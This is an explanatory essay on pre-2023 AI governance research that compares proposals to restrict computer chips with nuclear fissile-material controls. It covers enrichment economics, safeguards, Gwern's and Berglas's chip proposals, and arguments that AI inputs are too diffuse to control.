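# The search for an AI counterpart to fissile material in governance research before 2023

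## What made fissile material controllable

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and the kinds used in weapons are chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. No state has built a nuclear arsenal without at least one of them, both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh and measure what they find. Governments that wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore put much of their effort into controlling the material rather than the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

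Before 2023, researchers in AI governance (the study of how laws, institutions and norms might steer the development of AI) asked whether AI had an input that could play the same part as fissile material. They considered data, algorithms, skilled researchers and compute, meaning computing power and the hardware that supplies it. They were looking for a control point, which is an essential input that an outside party can restrict to limit who can make a product. The early view was that AI's inputs were too diffuse because they had too many holders or were too easy to copy. Later researchers came to see specialised chips as the best candidate. The nuclear case was the standard of comparison in this argument, though it is more complicated than the short version suggests.

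### Why a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium

When a neutron splits a suitable nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of splittings multiplies with each round, and in a bomb the whole sequence takes about a millionth of a second. Natural uranium cannot do this because nearly all of it is uranium-238, whose nuclei mostly absorb neutrons or slow them down without splitting. Only 0.711% is uranium-235, the variant (isotope) that splits readily, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. Uranium for weapons normally contains at least 90% uranium-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses a more cautious threshold and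 classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20% uranium-235.

Raising the share is hard because the two isotopes are chemically identical, so no acid or solvent will separate them. But their masses differ by 1.27%, and every enrichment method so far has used that difference.

Using plutonium avoids the problem. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Because it is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can extract it from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. This requires a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

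Designing a nuclear weapon turned out to be easier than producing the fissile material for it. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them for a credible bomb design using only public information and some computer support. They and a handful of colleagues had one within three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, reads the laboratory's report as an official admission that essentially no design secrets were left. But the physicists only had to produce a design on paper, without obtaining any fissile material. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), call producing that material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

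For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that a state that already holds plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal would need 7 to 10 days to turn it into finished bomb components. The estimate is 3 to 12 months if the state starts with uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. Both figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else.

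### From ore to weapon

Miners dig up uranium ore, and a mill concentrates it into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at modest temperatures. An enrichment plant raises the gas's share of uranium-235. Metalworkers then convert the enriched uranium to metal and machine it to shape.

The early steps of production are poor places to apply control. The IAEA measures a bomb's worth of material by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, 8 kg for plutonium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. Under the standard IAEA agreements, full inspection procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

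Enrichment is the difficult step. The modern method uses gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at very high speed in a vacuum. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 press slightly harder towards the wall, so gas drawn from one end is a little richer in uranium-235 than gas drawn from the other. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and passes milligrams per second, so engineers connect many of them in cascades, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow.

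The number of stages needed to enrich uranium depends on the separation factor, the amount by which one stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by about 1,260. In an idealised calculation, this takes about 40 stages at a factor of 1.2, the low end of the range Physics Today gives for centrifuges. Gaseous diffusion, the older method of pushing the gas through porous barriers, has a factor of at most 1.004 and needs about 1,800 stages. Much of the later trouble with nuclear control follows from centrifuges needing so many fewer stages.

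### Separative work and breakout time

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. The unit is one of mass (kilograms), not energy, and an MIT course note treats the cost of an enrichment job as directly proportional to it. The formula is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste (which engineers call tails) and feed. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream, and V is a "value function" that the physicist Paul Dirac derived.

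Producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural feed at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed, because uranium-235 is conserved. This leaves 217 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two, gives roughly 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU.

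The significant quantity of 25 kg refers to the uranium-235 alone, so at 90% enrichment the metal weighs 27.8 kg. At 193 SWU per kilogram, producing it takes about 5,400 SWU. Carlson (2024), in *HALEU*, a paper on reactor fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, calculates 5,370 SWU, starting from 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium. At the mid-2024 prices he uses for ordinary reactor fuel ($220 per kilogram of uranium, $60 for conversion, $175 per SWU), this would cost about $2.6 million, a trivial sum for a government. A would-be nuclear state lacks a plant, or a supplier willing to enrich to 90% on its behalf.

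Breakout time is the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The simplest calculation divides the separative work units (SWU) still needed by the SWU the plant can perform per year. A plant rated at 5,370 SWU a year needs a year if it starts from natural uranium.

Starting with uranium that is already enriched greatly shortens the time. From 5%, the usual upper level for power reactors, Carlson puts the remaining effort at 835 SWU, about 16% of the total. From 19.75% it is 345 SWU, a little over 6%, because most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238 while the concentration of uranium-235 is still low. These figures make the state's task look slightly easier than it is, since they assume wasteful tails of 2% and therefore a large stock. The state would need 815 kg of the 5% material, which at Carlson's 7.2 SWU per kilogram would already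 have taken nearly 5,900 SWU to produce. But it can do that earlier work openly, under inspection, by producing the material as reactor fuel.

Physics Today calculated what this meant for Iran's first-generation centrifuges, arranged in cascades of 164 machines. The last column is 27.8 kg divided by the annual output.

| Plant and method | Feed | Output at 90% per year | Time for 27.8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
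| 36 cascades, feeding product back through | Natural uranium | About 40 kg | About 8 months |
| 36 cascades, 12 of them rebuilt for high enrichment | Natural uranium | Over 90 kg | Under 4 months, plus weeks or months of rebuilding |
| 12 cascades built for high enrichment | Uranium at 3.5% | 90 kg | Under 4 months |
| 36 cascades built for high enrichment | Uranium at 3.5% | About 270 kg | About 5 weeks |

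All of this depends on the significant quantity, which is a convention. In a passage quoted by Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes it as commonly understood to be enough for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, a criticism restated in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If that is right, every time in the table should be proportionally shorter.

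### Six tests for a control point

The physics and the economics suggest what to ask of any input that someone proposes to control.

- Is it necessary? Fissile material is. A better design can reduce the amount but not remove the need.
- Is it hard to make? It was extremely hard in 1945, and it is a good deal easier now.
- Can outsiders detect that someone is making it? Reactors and diffusion plants are difficult to hide, centrifuge plants much less so. The material itself is radioactive, which helps inspectors and border officials identify it.
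- Can they count it? Two numbers, the mass and the enrichment, describe a stock of uranium well enough for most purposes.
- Is it excludable, meaning that people can be kept from obtaining it? Whoever guards a vault of plutonium can refuse to hand it over. Nobody can do that with a published bomb design.
- Can controllers separate its civilian use from its military use?

Opinion divides most on the last of these. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear activity, because power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessing. This is true of a country that buys its fuel and sends the waste away, but much less true of one that makes its own fuel. A centrifuge plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could, by the Physics Today estimate, produce highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.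 Reprocessing also has a civilian use. Carlson notes that Japan has a commercial plant, and that existing programmes turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. The difference between 5% and 90% enriched uranium is sharp and measurable, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Fissile material therefore only partly meets this test, which matters when the same test is applied to AI.

Some of the vocabulary here comes from later work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and as the product of an extremely concentrated supply chain. These criteria are convenient for assessing the debates of 2008 to 2022, but they are applied in hindsight. If an early author missed one of them, the question may not yet have been raised.

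### Treaty, inspectors and suppliers

The legal foundation is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and accepted permanent inspection. In return, they were to receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that already had weapons were to disarm eventually.

The IAEA uses safeguards, a set of technical measures, to verify that states keep their undertakings. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Inspectors practise material accountancy, checking declared stocks and movements against measurements to find out whether any material is missing. They also use seals, surveillance and environmental samples. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other governments to react, so material that could be converted into a bomb within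 days needs more frequent checks than material that would take months.

Safeguards are meant to deter through timely detection, according to Physics Today, and do not physically stop anyone. For decades, inspectors concentrated on sites that states had declared. The discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states led the IAEA to strengthen the system in the 1990s. The model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

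In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but coverage was uneven. In India, Israel and Pakistan safeguards covered only specified items, and in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States they covered only facilities selected from those each government had offered. The countries with nuclear weapons therefore face the lightest checks. Even a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for certain military uses, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

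Supplier countries also set their own rules. The Zangger Committee, which began meeting in 1971, drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export requires safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published broader guidelines since 1978. A second part covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Under the version reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), suppliers should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient belongs to the treaty and complies fully with it. Policing the dual-use goods is laborious because each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count that Sastry and colleagues cite.

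### Centrifuges and the limits of supply control

This system took shape when enriching uranium was a project for great powers. Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), recalls that the wartime complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fit in a school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator and enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. He puts the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

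A centrifuge plant is also hard to detect. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a catering business, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion. Physics Today estimated that a covert plant could fit into 500 square metres, which implies a load of about 80 kilowatts. It also estimated that the traces of gas the plant leaks would be undetectable more than a few kilometres away. American officials had anticipated this problem. The National Security Archive (2012) published a declassified report, by then about fifty years old, in which a contractor judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build.

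In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could catch. His evidence was the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries, together with formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. If he is right, governments cannot rely on technology controls as heavily as they do, and policy has to address why states want the bomb.

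The record supports Kemp only in part. The programmes that worried governments most used foreign help. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and took them home to Pakistan. He later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq's effort floundered until disaffected German engineers joined it. These cases suggest that cutting off suppliers slows a programme, but they don't refute Kemp, because a state that could manage alone may still use foreign help to save time. Kemp acknowledged to MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research programme remains hard, that Libya and possibly Iraq fell short at this, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

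A larger difficulty is telling whether controls explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues think the political and technical regimes "likely deserve some credit" for this, and for the absence of any nuclear terrorism. Kemp points to countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built weapons, and credits alliances, trade and norms. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that specialists have disagreed over supply and demand since 1945. Kemp's explanation is more convincing for industrialised states, which plainly could have gone further and chose not to. His evidence has little bearing on terrorist groups, for whom getting the material probably remains the main obstacle.

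Technical measures can slow breakout, within limits. One proposal in Physics Today was to store enriched uranium away from the centrifuges, as an oxide that a state could not feed straight back in. Enriched feed makes breakout about three times faster, but a state with a large plant can break out even from natural uranium.

Detection did not deter North Korea from building a bomb. Its first bomb material was plutonium from a reactor at Yongbyon that inspectors knew well. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. Its enrichment program was more secret. Reports in 2002 linked the country to Khan's network, but according to Physics Today, the only evidence of an enrichment plant that had emerged by July 2008 was traces of highly enriched uranium on some documents. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges.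 Kemp counts it among the difficult cases because it has so few ties to other countries, and a government that isolated has little to lose when inspectors report their findings.

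## Early proposals to restrict computer chips, 2008 to 2014

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, a paper that circulated in several versions from about 2008, Anthony Berglas proposed controlling computer chips the way governments control nuclear fuel. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern independently reached a similar idea in *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012 and worked it out in far more detail. Berglas later withdrew his proposal, and Gwern doubted that governments would ever agree to such controls.

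### Berglas's moratorium

Berglas thought that stopping people from writing intelligent programs would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. He thought that once AI was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish it. Making fast chips, by contrast, required large investments, ultra-pure silicon, very precise machinery and big teams of specialists. He therefore proposed "a moratorium on producing faster computers", in a passage that Gwern later quoted.

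His precedent was nuclear fuel, and he thought people were still alive because the fuel is much harder to make than the bomb. To show that a ban could be worth the sacrifice, he imagined a safe and affordable car that ran on plutonium. Society would reject it however expensive petrol became, because such cars would spread bomb material everywhere.

The comparison with plutonium works reasonably well for the manufacture of new chips but badly for computers already in use. Unlike plutonium, computers were already in offices and homes around the world, and a ban on faster ones would have left all of them running. If a small team could build an AI once hardware was fast enough, the ban had to begin before then, and nobody knew how fast that was. Berglas had no threshold equivalent to the significant quantity that nuclear inspectors use.

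Sotala's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) presented a survey, written with Roman Yampolskiy, of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. According to a note in the survey, quoted by Gwern, Berglas had since told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought hardware could be restricted effectively, or AGI prevented in any other way. The note does not explain why he changed his mind.

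### Brain emulation and its need for computing power

Gwern found Berglas's passage only after writing his own essay, which had a narrower target. He distinguished two routes to machine intelligence: whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a detailed copy of it as software, and AI designed from scratch. Emulation depends mainly on powerful hardware and designed AI mainly on good ideas, so slower hardware progress would make emulation less likely to come first. Some people wanted to keep emulation from coming first because they regarded emulated minds as untrustworthy and dangerous. Gwern assumed they were right and asked whether restricting chips could work.

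The argument is that emulating a brain takes enormous computing power, which will be available only if Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it depends on new chip factories, or fabs. These are so few, expensive and conspicuous that governments could regulate them.

The first step in the argument was the least certain, because nobody had established how detailed a model of the brain needed to be. The estimates he used ranged from 10^18 FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) for a coarse model to 10^43 for one that tracks single molecules. Supercomputers would reach the first figure by 2019 and the second by 2111. If the coarse model was enough, governments had about seven years from the essay's publication to agree on a worldwide regime and make it effective, but if the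 molecular model was necessary, they had a century and perhaps no need to do anything.

Emulation also faces obstacles other than computing power. When Gwern submitted the essay to Hacker News, a technology forum, in October 2013, a commenter objected that emulation would first require inventing new imaging techniques to scan the brain. This weakens the case for controlling emulation through chips, since scanning might be the real bottleneck.

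### Few fabs, and very large ones

The evidence on chip manufacturing is the strongest part of the essay, though Gwern kept revising it after 2012 and its figures date from different times. He wrote that fewer than 14 companies accounted for most of world production, but did not date the count. A presentation from July 2012 listed about 20 manufacturers able to make chips at 130 nanometres, an old process generation, and only 5 at 22 or 20 nanometres, then the newest. Many well-known chip companies own no fabrication plants and only design chips or license designs.

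He attributed the concentration to cost. These are the sums he collected, not adjusted for inflation. TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms.

| Date of figure | Plant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Typical new fab | About $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | Typical new fab | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| 2010 | Typical new fab | About $5 billion |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | Over $9.3 billion |
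| 2015 | TSMC's next planned fab | Over $26 billion |

Gwern compared these costs with that of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The project employed 130,000 people and cost about $2 billion at the time, or $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The 2012 plant cost about a third as much, and the 2015 plan roughly the same amount. The comparison helps show who can afford to enter chipmaking, but is less useful for judging secrecy or difficulty, because a chipmaker buys much of its equipment from suppliers, while the wartime physicists had to invent theirs.

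According to sources he quoted, the cost of fabs or their tools doubled every three or four years, though his own figures imply a doubling time closer to four or five years. If this growth continued, he thought a leading fab could cost more than $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. He later added a much lower figure of over $32 billion for TSMC's 1-nanometre generation in 2028.

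Gwern thought the economies of scale in chipmaking were too large for regulation to push production into many small plants, as it would if large plants were only a little cheaper. Manufacturers also get better as they produce more, a pattern researchers have found in some 60 technologies. Splitting up production would therefore make chips more expensive and slow progress, which was the regulator's aim.

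Fabs are also hard to hide, much more so than uranium enrichment plants have been since the introduction of the centrifuge. One fab he describes drew 55 to 65 megawatts. Intel's Fab 11X had 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, and the company expected its Fab 42 to take about 10.5 million hours of labour to build. A modern fab uses some 700 or 800 times the power of the covert centrifuge plant that Physics Today imagined, and Fab 11X's cleanrooms alone have more than 70 times that plant's floor space.

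Chipmakers could also evade a rule without building a hidden factory. Gwern observed that most counterfeit electronics come from legitimate factories, some of which run extra shifts off the books. He proposed no counterpart to material accountancy, which nuclear inspectors use to catch diversion from declared plants.

### What regulation was meant to do

Gwern reasoned that if research on better chips stopped, manufacturers would cut costs somewhat further with existing methods and then stall. A regulator with worldwide authority could therefore withdraw research subsidies, regulate chip factories or impose penalties, without taking away anyone's computer. He answered the objection that Moore's law had survived for sixty years by saying that nobody had tried to stop it. The American government had subsidised it, first as an advantage over the Soviet Union and later as a pillar of the economy.

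Gwern acknowledged that more expensive processors would hurt poor countries and every product that relies on cheap chips, and that slower growth would cause deaths. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the essay in March 2012, added that better computers help people design drugs and save energy, so a halt would worsen other dangers. Gwern agreed, and said that whether the policy was desirable depended on some difficult calculations.

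### What Gwern took from nuclear proliferation

Gwern cited nuclear weapons as a case where controls had worked better than people expected. In 1960 John F. Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by 1964. In 2012, sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, Gwern counted eight (the usual count is nine), and several countries had given up weapons or programmes.

The second, less familiar lesson he drew was that governments can suppress cutting-edge technology much more easily than designs that are decades old. Countries that developed nuclear weapons late have built crude bombs, far behind American and Russian designs, partly because advanced weapons depend on practical know-how that documents don't convey. To keep up a nuclear version of Moore's law, North Korea would have to double the yield of its bombs every 18 months or so, and would soon have to design weapons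 larger than any the superpowers ever tested.

This fits Kemp's history of the 1960s centrifuge. It also shows how far the chip proposal departs from the nuclear controls it was modeled on. Those controls are meant to keep countries from reaching a capability that others have had since 1945, whereas the chip regime would have left the existing capability in place and stopped everyone from going further. That is easier, but it helps only if the dangerous system needs chips that do not exist yet.

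Gwern also drew a discouraging lesson about political will from the history of nuclear weapons. In the late 1940s, some people proposed a world government with sole control of these weapons. The United States chose an arms race instead, even though the danger was plain and it still had a monopoly. The case for acting against chips was weaker in every respect.

He thought Chinese agreement especially unlikely. The architect of China's Loongson processor expected to match Intel around 2031, so if brain emulation arrived in the 2040s, the leading fabs might by then be in China. The Chinese government depended on economic growth, tended to see international agreements as rigged against it, and felt entitled to do whatever the West had done during its own development. Large chip companies would also have the money to defend themselves politically. He speculated that East Asian cultures might be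 more at ease with robots. He expected many of these attitudes to soften before 2040, but still considered agreement a remote possibility.

### The debate on LessWrong

The sharpest objection came from a commenter called "see", who accepted that stopping chip progress might be physically easier than stopping nuclear proliferation but argued that it would be politically harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed no controls on the five countries already making nuclear weapons, which had an interest in forming a cartel and the power to enforce it. Many of the countries best able to defy the cartel already had American protection through NATO. A halt to chip progress, like cuts in carbon emissions, would put every participant at an immediate disadvantage, so the main manufacturing countries would never sign. If some countries did ban better chips, anyone there who needed computing power would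 be tempted to smuggle them in.

Gwern replied that experts had been just as sure that nuclear controls would fail, and that defying a chip ban would be technically harder for a country than building a bomb. He added that a state making chips keeps little of their value because they are small and easily traded, while a bomb stays with its owner. This does not really answer the objection, because a country has little reason to make chips when it can buy the best ones, but under a worldwide halt nobody would be selling better chips, so the reward for defecting would be large.

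In a part of his answer that has held up better, he asked how many decades China would need to catch up if the United States or a world government cut it off from foreign suppliers for the "hundreds and thousands" of specialised steps in making an advanced chip. The essay had treated China as a partner whose consent was necessary, but in the comment he considered shutting it out. Supply-chain researchers examined a similar idea in detail several years later.

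Dmytry, another commenter, disputed the economics. He argued that several billion dollars for a fab was cheap because many customers would pay several times the going price if they had no alternative, and that the luxury market alone could sustain the industry. Gwern pointed out that the most expensive Intel processor he could find at an online retailer cost $1,050, which suggested a low limit on what customers would pay. But that price came from a competitive market for desktop parts, so it is weak evidence of what businesses would pay when supply was short.

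The early proposals had one piece of evidence on how quickly a concentrated industry recovers. In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck the centre of a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. "See" found no reason to expect lasting harm to prices, since research had continued and the plants would reopen. Gwern predicted that prices would resume their old rate of decline but not return to their earlier trend. Both were too optimistic. Gwern had forecast about 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the actual figure was 33. The flood was not the only cause, because mergers had meanwhile reduced the industry to three manufacturers.

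### AI that might need less hardware

Gwern conceded at the outset that AI designed from scratch might need far less computing power than an emulated brain, if efficient algorithms existed. This was not a problem for him, because his proposal was meant to favour designed AI over brain emulation, but it was a serious problem for Berglas, who wanted to stop AI altogether.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the journal version of the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explained why a designed AI might need less computing power than a brain emulation. An emulation may have to reproduce the brain's low-level details, while engineers designing an AI can choose principles that suit their hardware. They borrowed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to learn aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it carries passengers. They also gave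 an analogy in favor of emulation, that someone who knows no architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's figures suggest that a ban on faster chips might already have come too late. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed about 10^16 FLOP per second. One estimate of the human brain's capacity was 10^14 operations per second, a hundredth of that figure, and another was 10^17, ten times more. They warned that the two units are not directly comparable. They thought hardware might advance faster than software, so that whoever eventually wrote the software would have enough cheap machines to run thousands or millions of copies. They called this a hardware overhang. Slower chip production would shrink the overhang, but it could not remove machines already in use, and Amazon and Google were renting out large amounts of computing power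 by the hour.

The survey generally favoured regulation, but the schemes it reviewed mostly dealt with research: review boards for dangerous projects, a treaty under which experts could trigger a temporary ban, and mass surveillance to catch secret work. It agreed with writers who argued that AGI would be much harder to detect than a nuclear programme because it needs much less infrastructure. Elsewhere, it acknowledged that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

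## The argument that AI's inputs were too widely spread, 2014 to 2018

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in this way before Sotala and Yampolskiy did. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", closely protected information and raw materials that were practically impossible to get. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

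Between 2014 and 2018 several writers on AI policy made similar claims about AI in particular. Their argument has five premises:

- Small teams, or even individuals, can build advanced AI.
- The hardware is ordinary equipment that anyone can buy.
- Researchers publish their methods, and other people copy them at almost no cost.
- Most uses of AI are civilian, and the dangerous ones look much the same.
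- The work leaves no visible signature for an inspector to find.

To conclude that AI has no counterpart to fissile material, a researcher has to show that every essential input is beyond a controller's reach, because a builder who lacks even one can't finish. Evidence that some inputs are widely spread is not enough. Nuclear weapons, for example, could still be controlled even though bomb designs were freely available.

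### Scherer's four features of AI research

The lawyer Matthew Scherer gave the most careful version of the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), which named four features of AI research that would make it hard to regulate before it caused harm. It can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It can be diffuse, because people working on a single component may live far apart. It can be discrete, because people can design the components in different places and at different times without coordinating. And it can be opaque, because a developer can keep the inner workings secret and outsiders may be unable to work them out from the finished product.

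Scherer contrasted this with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, including nuclear technology. Those needed expensive plants and operators who had to be on site, so regulators had little trouble establishing who was creating a risk and where. An AI developer needed only a fairly modern computer and an internet connection, and could work from "a garage, a dorm room, or the lobby of a train station". In 2009 the law professor John McGinnis had written that institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research. Scherer thought even this overstated the resources required.

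Much of his evidence came from scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone can propose changes to. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.

These figures show that many scattered people can contribute to AI software. They are weak evidence of whether a few of those people could build the most capable systems, as the small-team premise requires. People can improve a library of standard tools without being able to build everything that its most ambitious users can.

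Small teams could take part in AI research when Scherer was writing, but he already doubted that they would build the leading systems. He reported that Google had paid $500 million in January 2014 for DeepMind, a British AI company and one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies Google bought in 2013 and 2014. He expected economies of scale, money and skilled staff to give large organisations a considerable advantage, and the most significant advances to come from companies that regulators could easily identify.

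### AlexNet and the ordinary computer

The best evidence that small teams with ordinary hardware could advance AI was an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network, a system that learns by adjusting millions of numbers to improve its answers. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

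Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million images in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for computer games and cost roughly $500 each. At full load the pair drew about half a kilowatt, whereas a hypothetical covert centrifuge plant described in *Physics Today* would draw about 80 kilowatts. The three-person team beat every other entrant in the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and their method soon dominated the field. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the share of ImageNet images that the best systems labelled correctly rose from around 70% to 98% within about half a decade, passing the human benchmark of 95%.

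In 2014, AlexNet supported the argument that AI's inputs were too widely spread to control. No inspector could have found the project, and no export rule then in force would have stopped it. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues also reported that the memory on their graphics cards and the time they were willing to wait had limited the size of the network. They expected better results from faster processors and larger sets of images alone, which was reason to expect that people would soon use more hardware. When Scherer's article appeared in spring 2016, the largest version of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 conventional ones.

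The GTX 580 was also "ordinary" only in the sense that anyone could buy one. It was very hard to make, as Gwern's evidence on fabs had shown. It was easy to buy because the manufacturer wanted to sell as many as possible and governments didn't object. Highly enriched uranium is scarce partly because it is hard to make and partly because governments stop people from selling it. The ease of buying a graphics card in 2012 was therefore weak evidence about whether governments could restrict such cards.

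Few people drew this distinction at the time. In one online exchange, a commenter pointed out that it had been a long time since governments limited exports of the PlayStation 2 games console for fear that its chips would help someone build cruise missiles. The commenter argued that getting compute, unlike getting fissile material, was cheap and brought the buyer into conflict with nobody. Another person replied, half-seriously, that energy is the main limit on very large computations, so a project big enough to simulate a brain would need fissile material or a comparable source of power.

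The first commenter was right about a few processors, but the joke contains the better argument, because a large enough project would need a power supply that is neither cheap nor easy to hide. Nuclear inspectors also care about quantity, and the availability of small samples of ore does not put uranium beyond control.

### What free copying proves

The premise about published methods was the best supported of the five. Joy had observed that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and "can be freely copied". Brundage and colleagues, a group of 26 authors who drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, could already see this happening in AI. Other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and many papers came with source code. The group's report said that attackers might find powerful computers or drones costly to obtain or reproduce, but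 that software and scientific findings were generally much easier to get.

The report understates the importance of its own contrast between code, which could be copied freely, and hardware, which could be copied less freely. If access to hardware can be restricted, freely available code helps only those who already have the hardware.

Copying an AI result also took some skill. Brundage and colleagues included a diagram showing that the skill needed to reproduce a result falls as its inventors release more. An imitator needs the most skill when working from a vague description, less with pseudocode (an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language), and least with source code, trained models and tutorials. AI researchers in these years often released all of this material because their field prized openness. Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers might release less by assessing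 risks before publication, sharing sensitive results only with trusted groups, or letting customers use a system over the internet without receiving its code.

The report described limits on the spread of code as "unlikely to succeed fully" by themselves, because some people would ignore the rules and a determined actor with enough money could obtain the code by espionage. It still said that a combination of measures, including more secure systems and responsible disclosure of dangerous findings, could reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

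### Civilian uses

Joy thought the situation in 1945 had been simpler because nuclear technologies were "reasonably separable into commercial and military uses". Weapons work could go on in secret at national laboratories, and radioactivity made tests easy to detect. The newer technologies were not separable in this way, and their commercial potential was so large that he could hardly imagine governments confining them to national laboratories.

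Brundage and colleagues made the same point about AI with more specific examples. A program that looks for weaknesses in software can help people repair them or exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. They called AI dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and doubted that researchers could avoid producing work that someone might use for harm.

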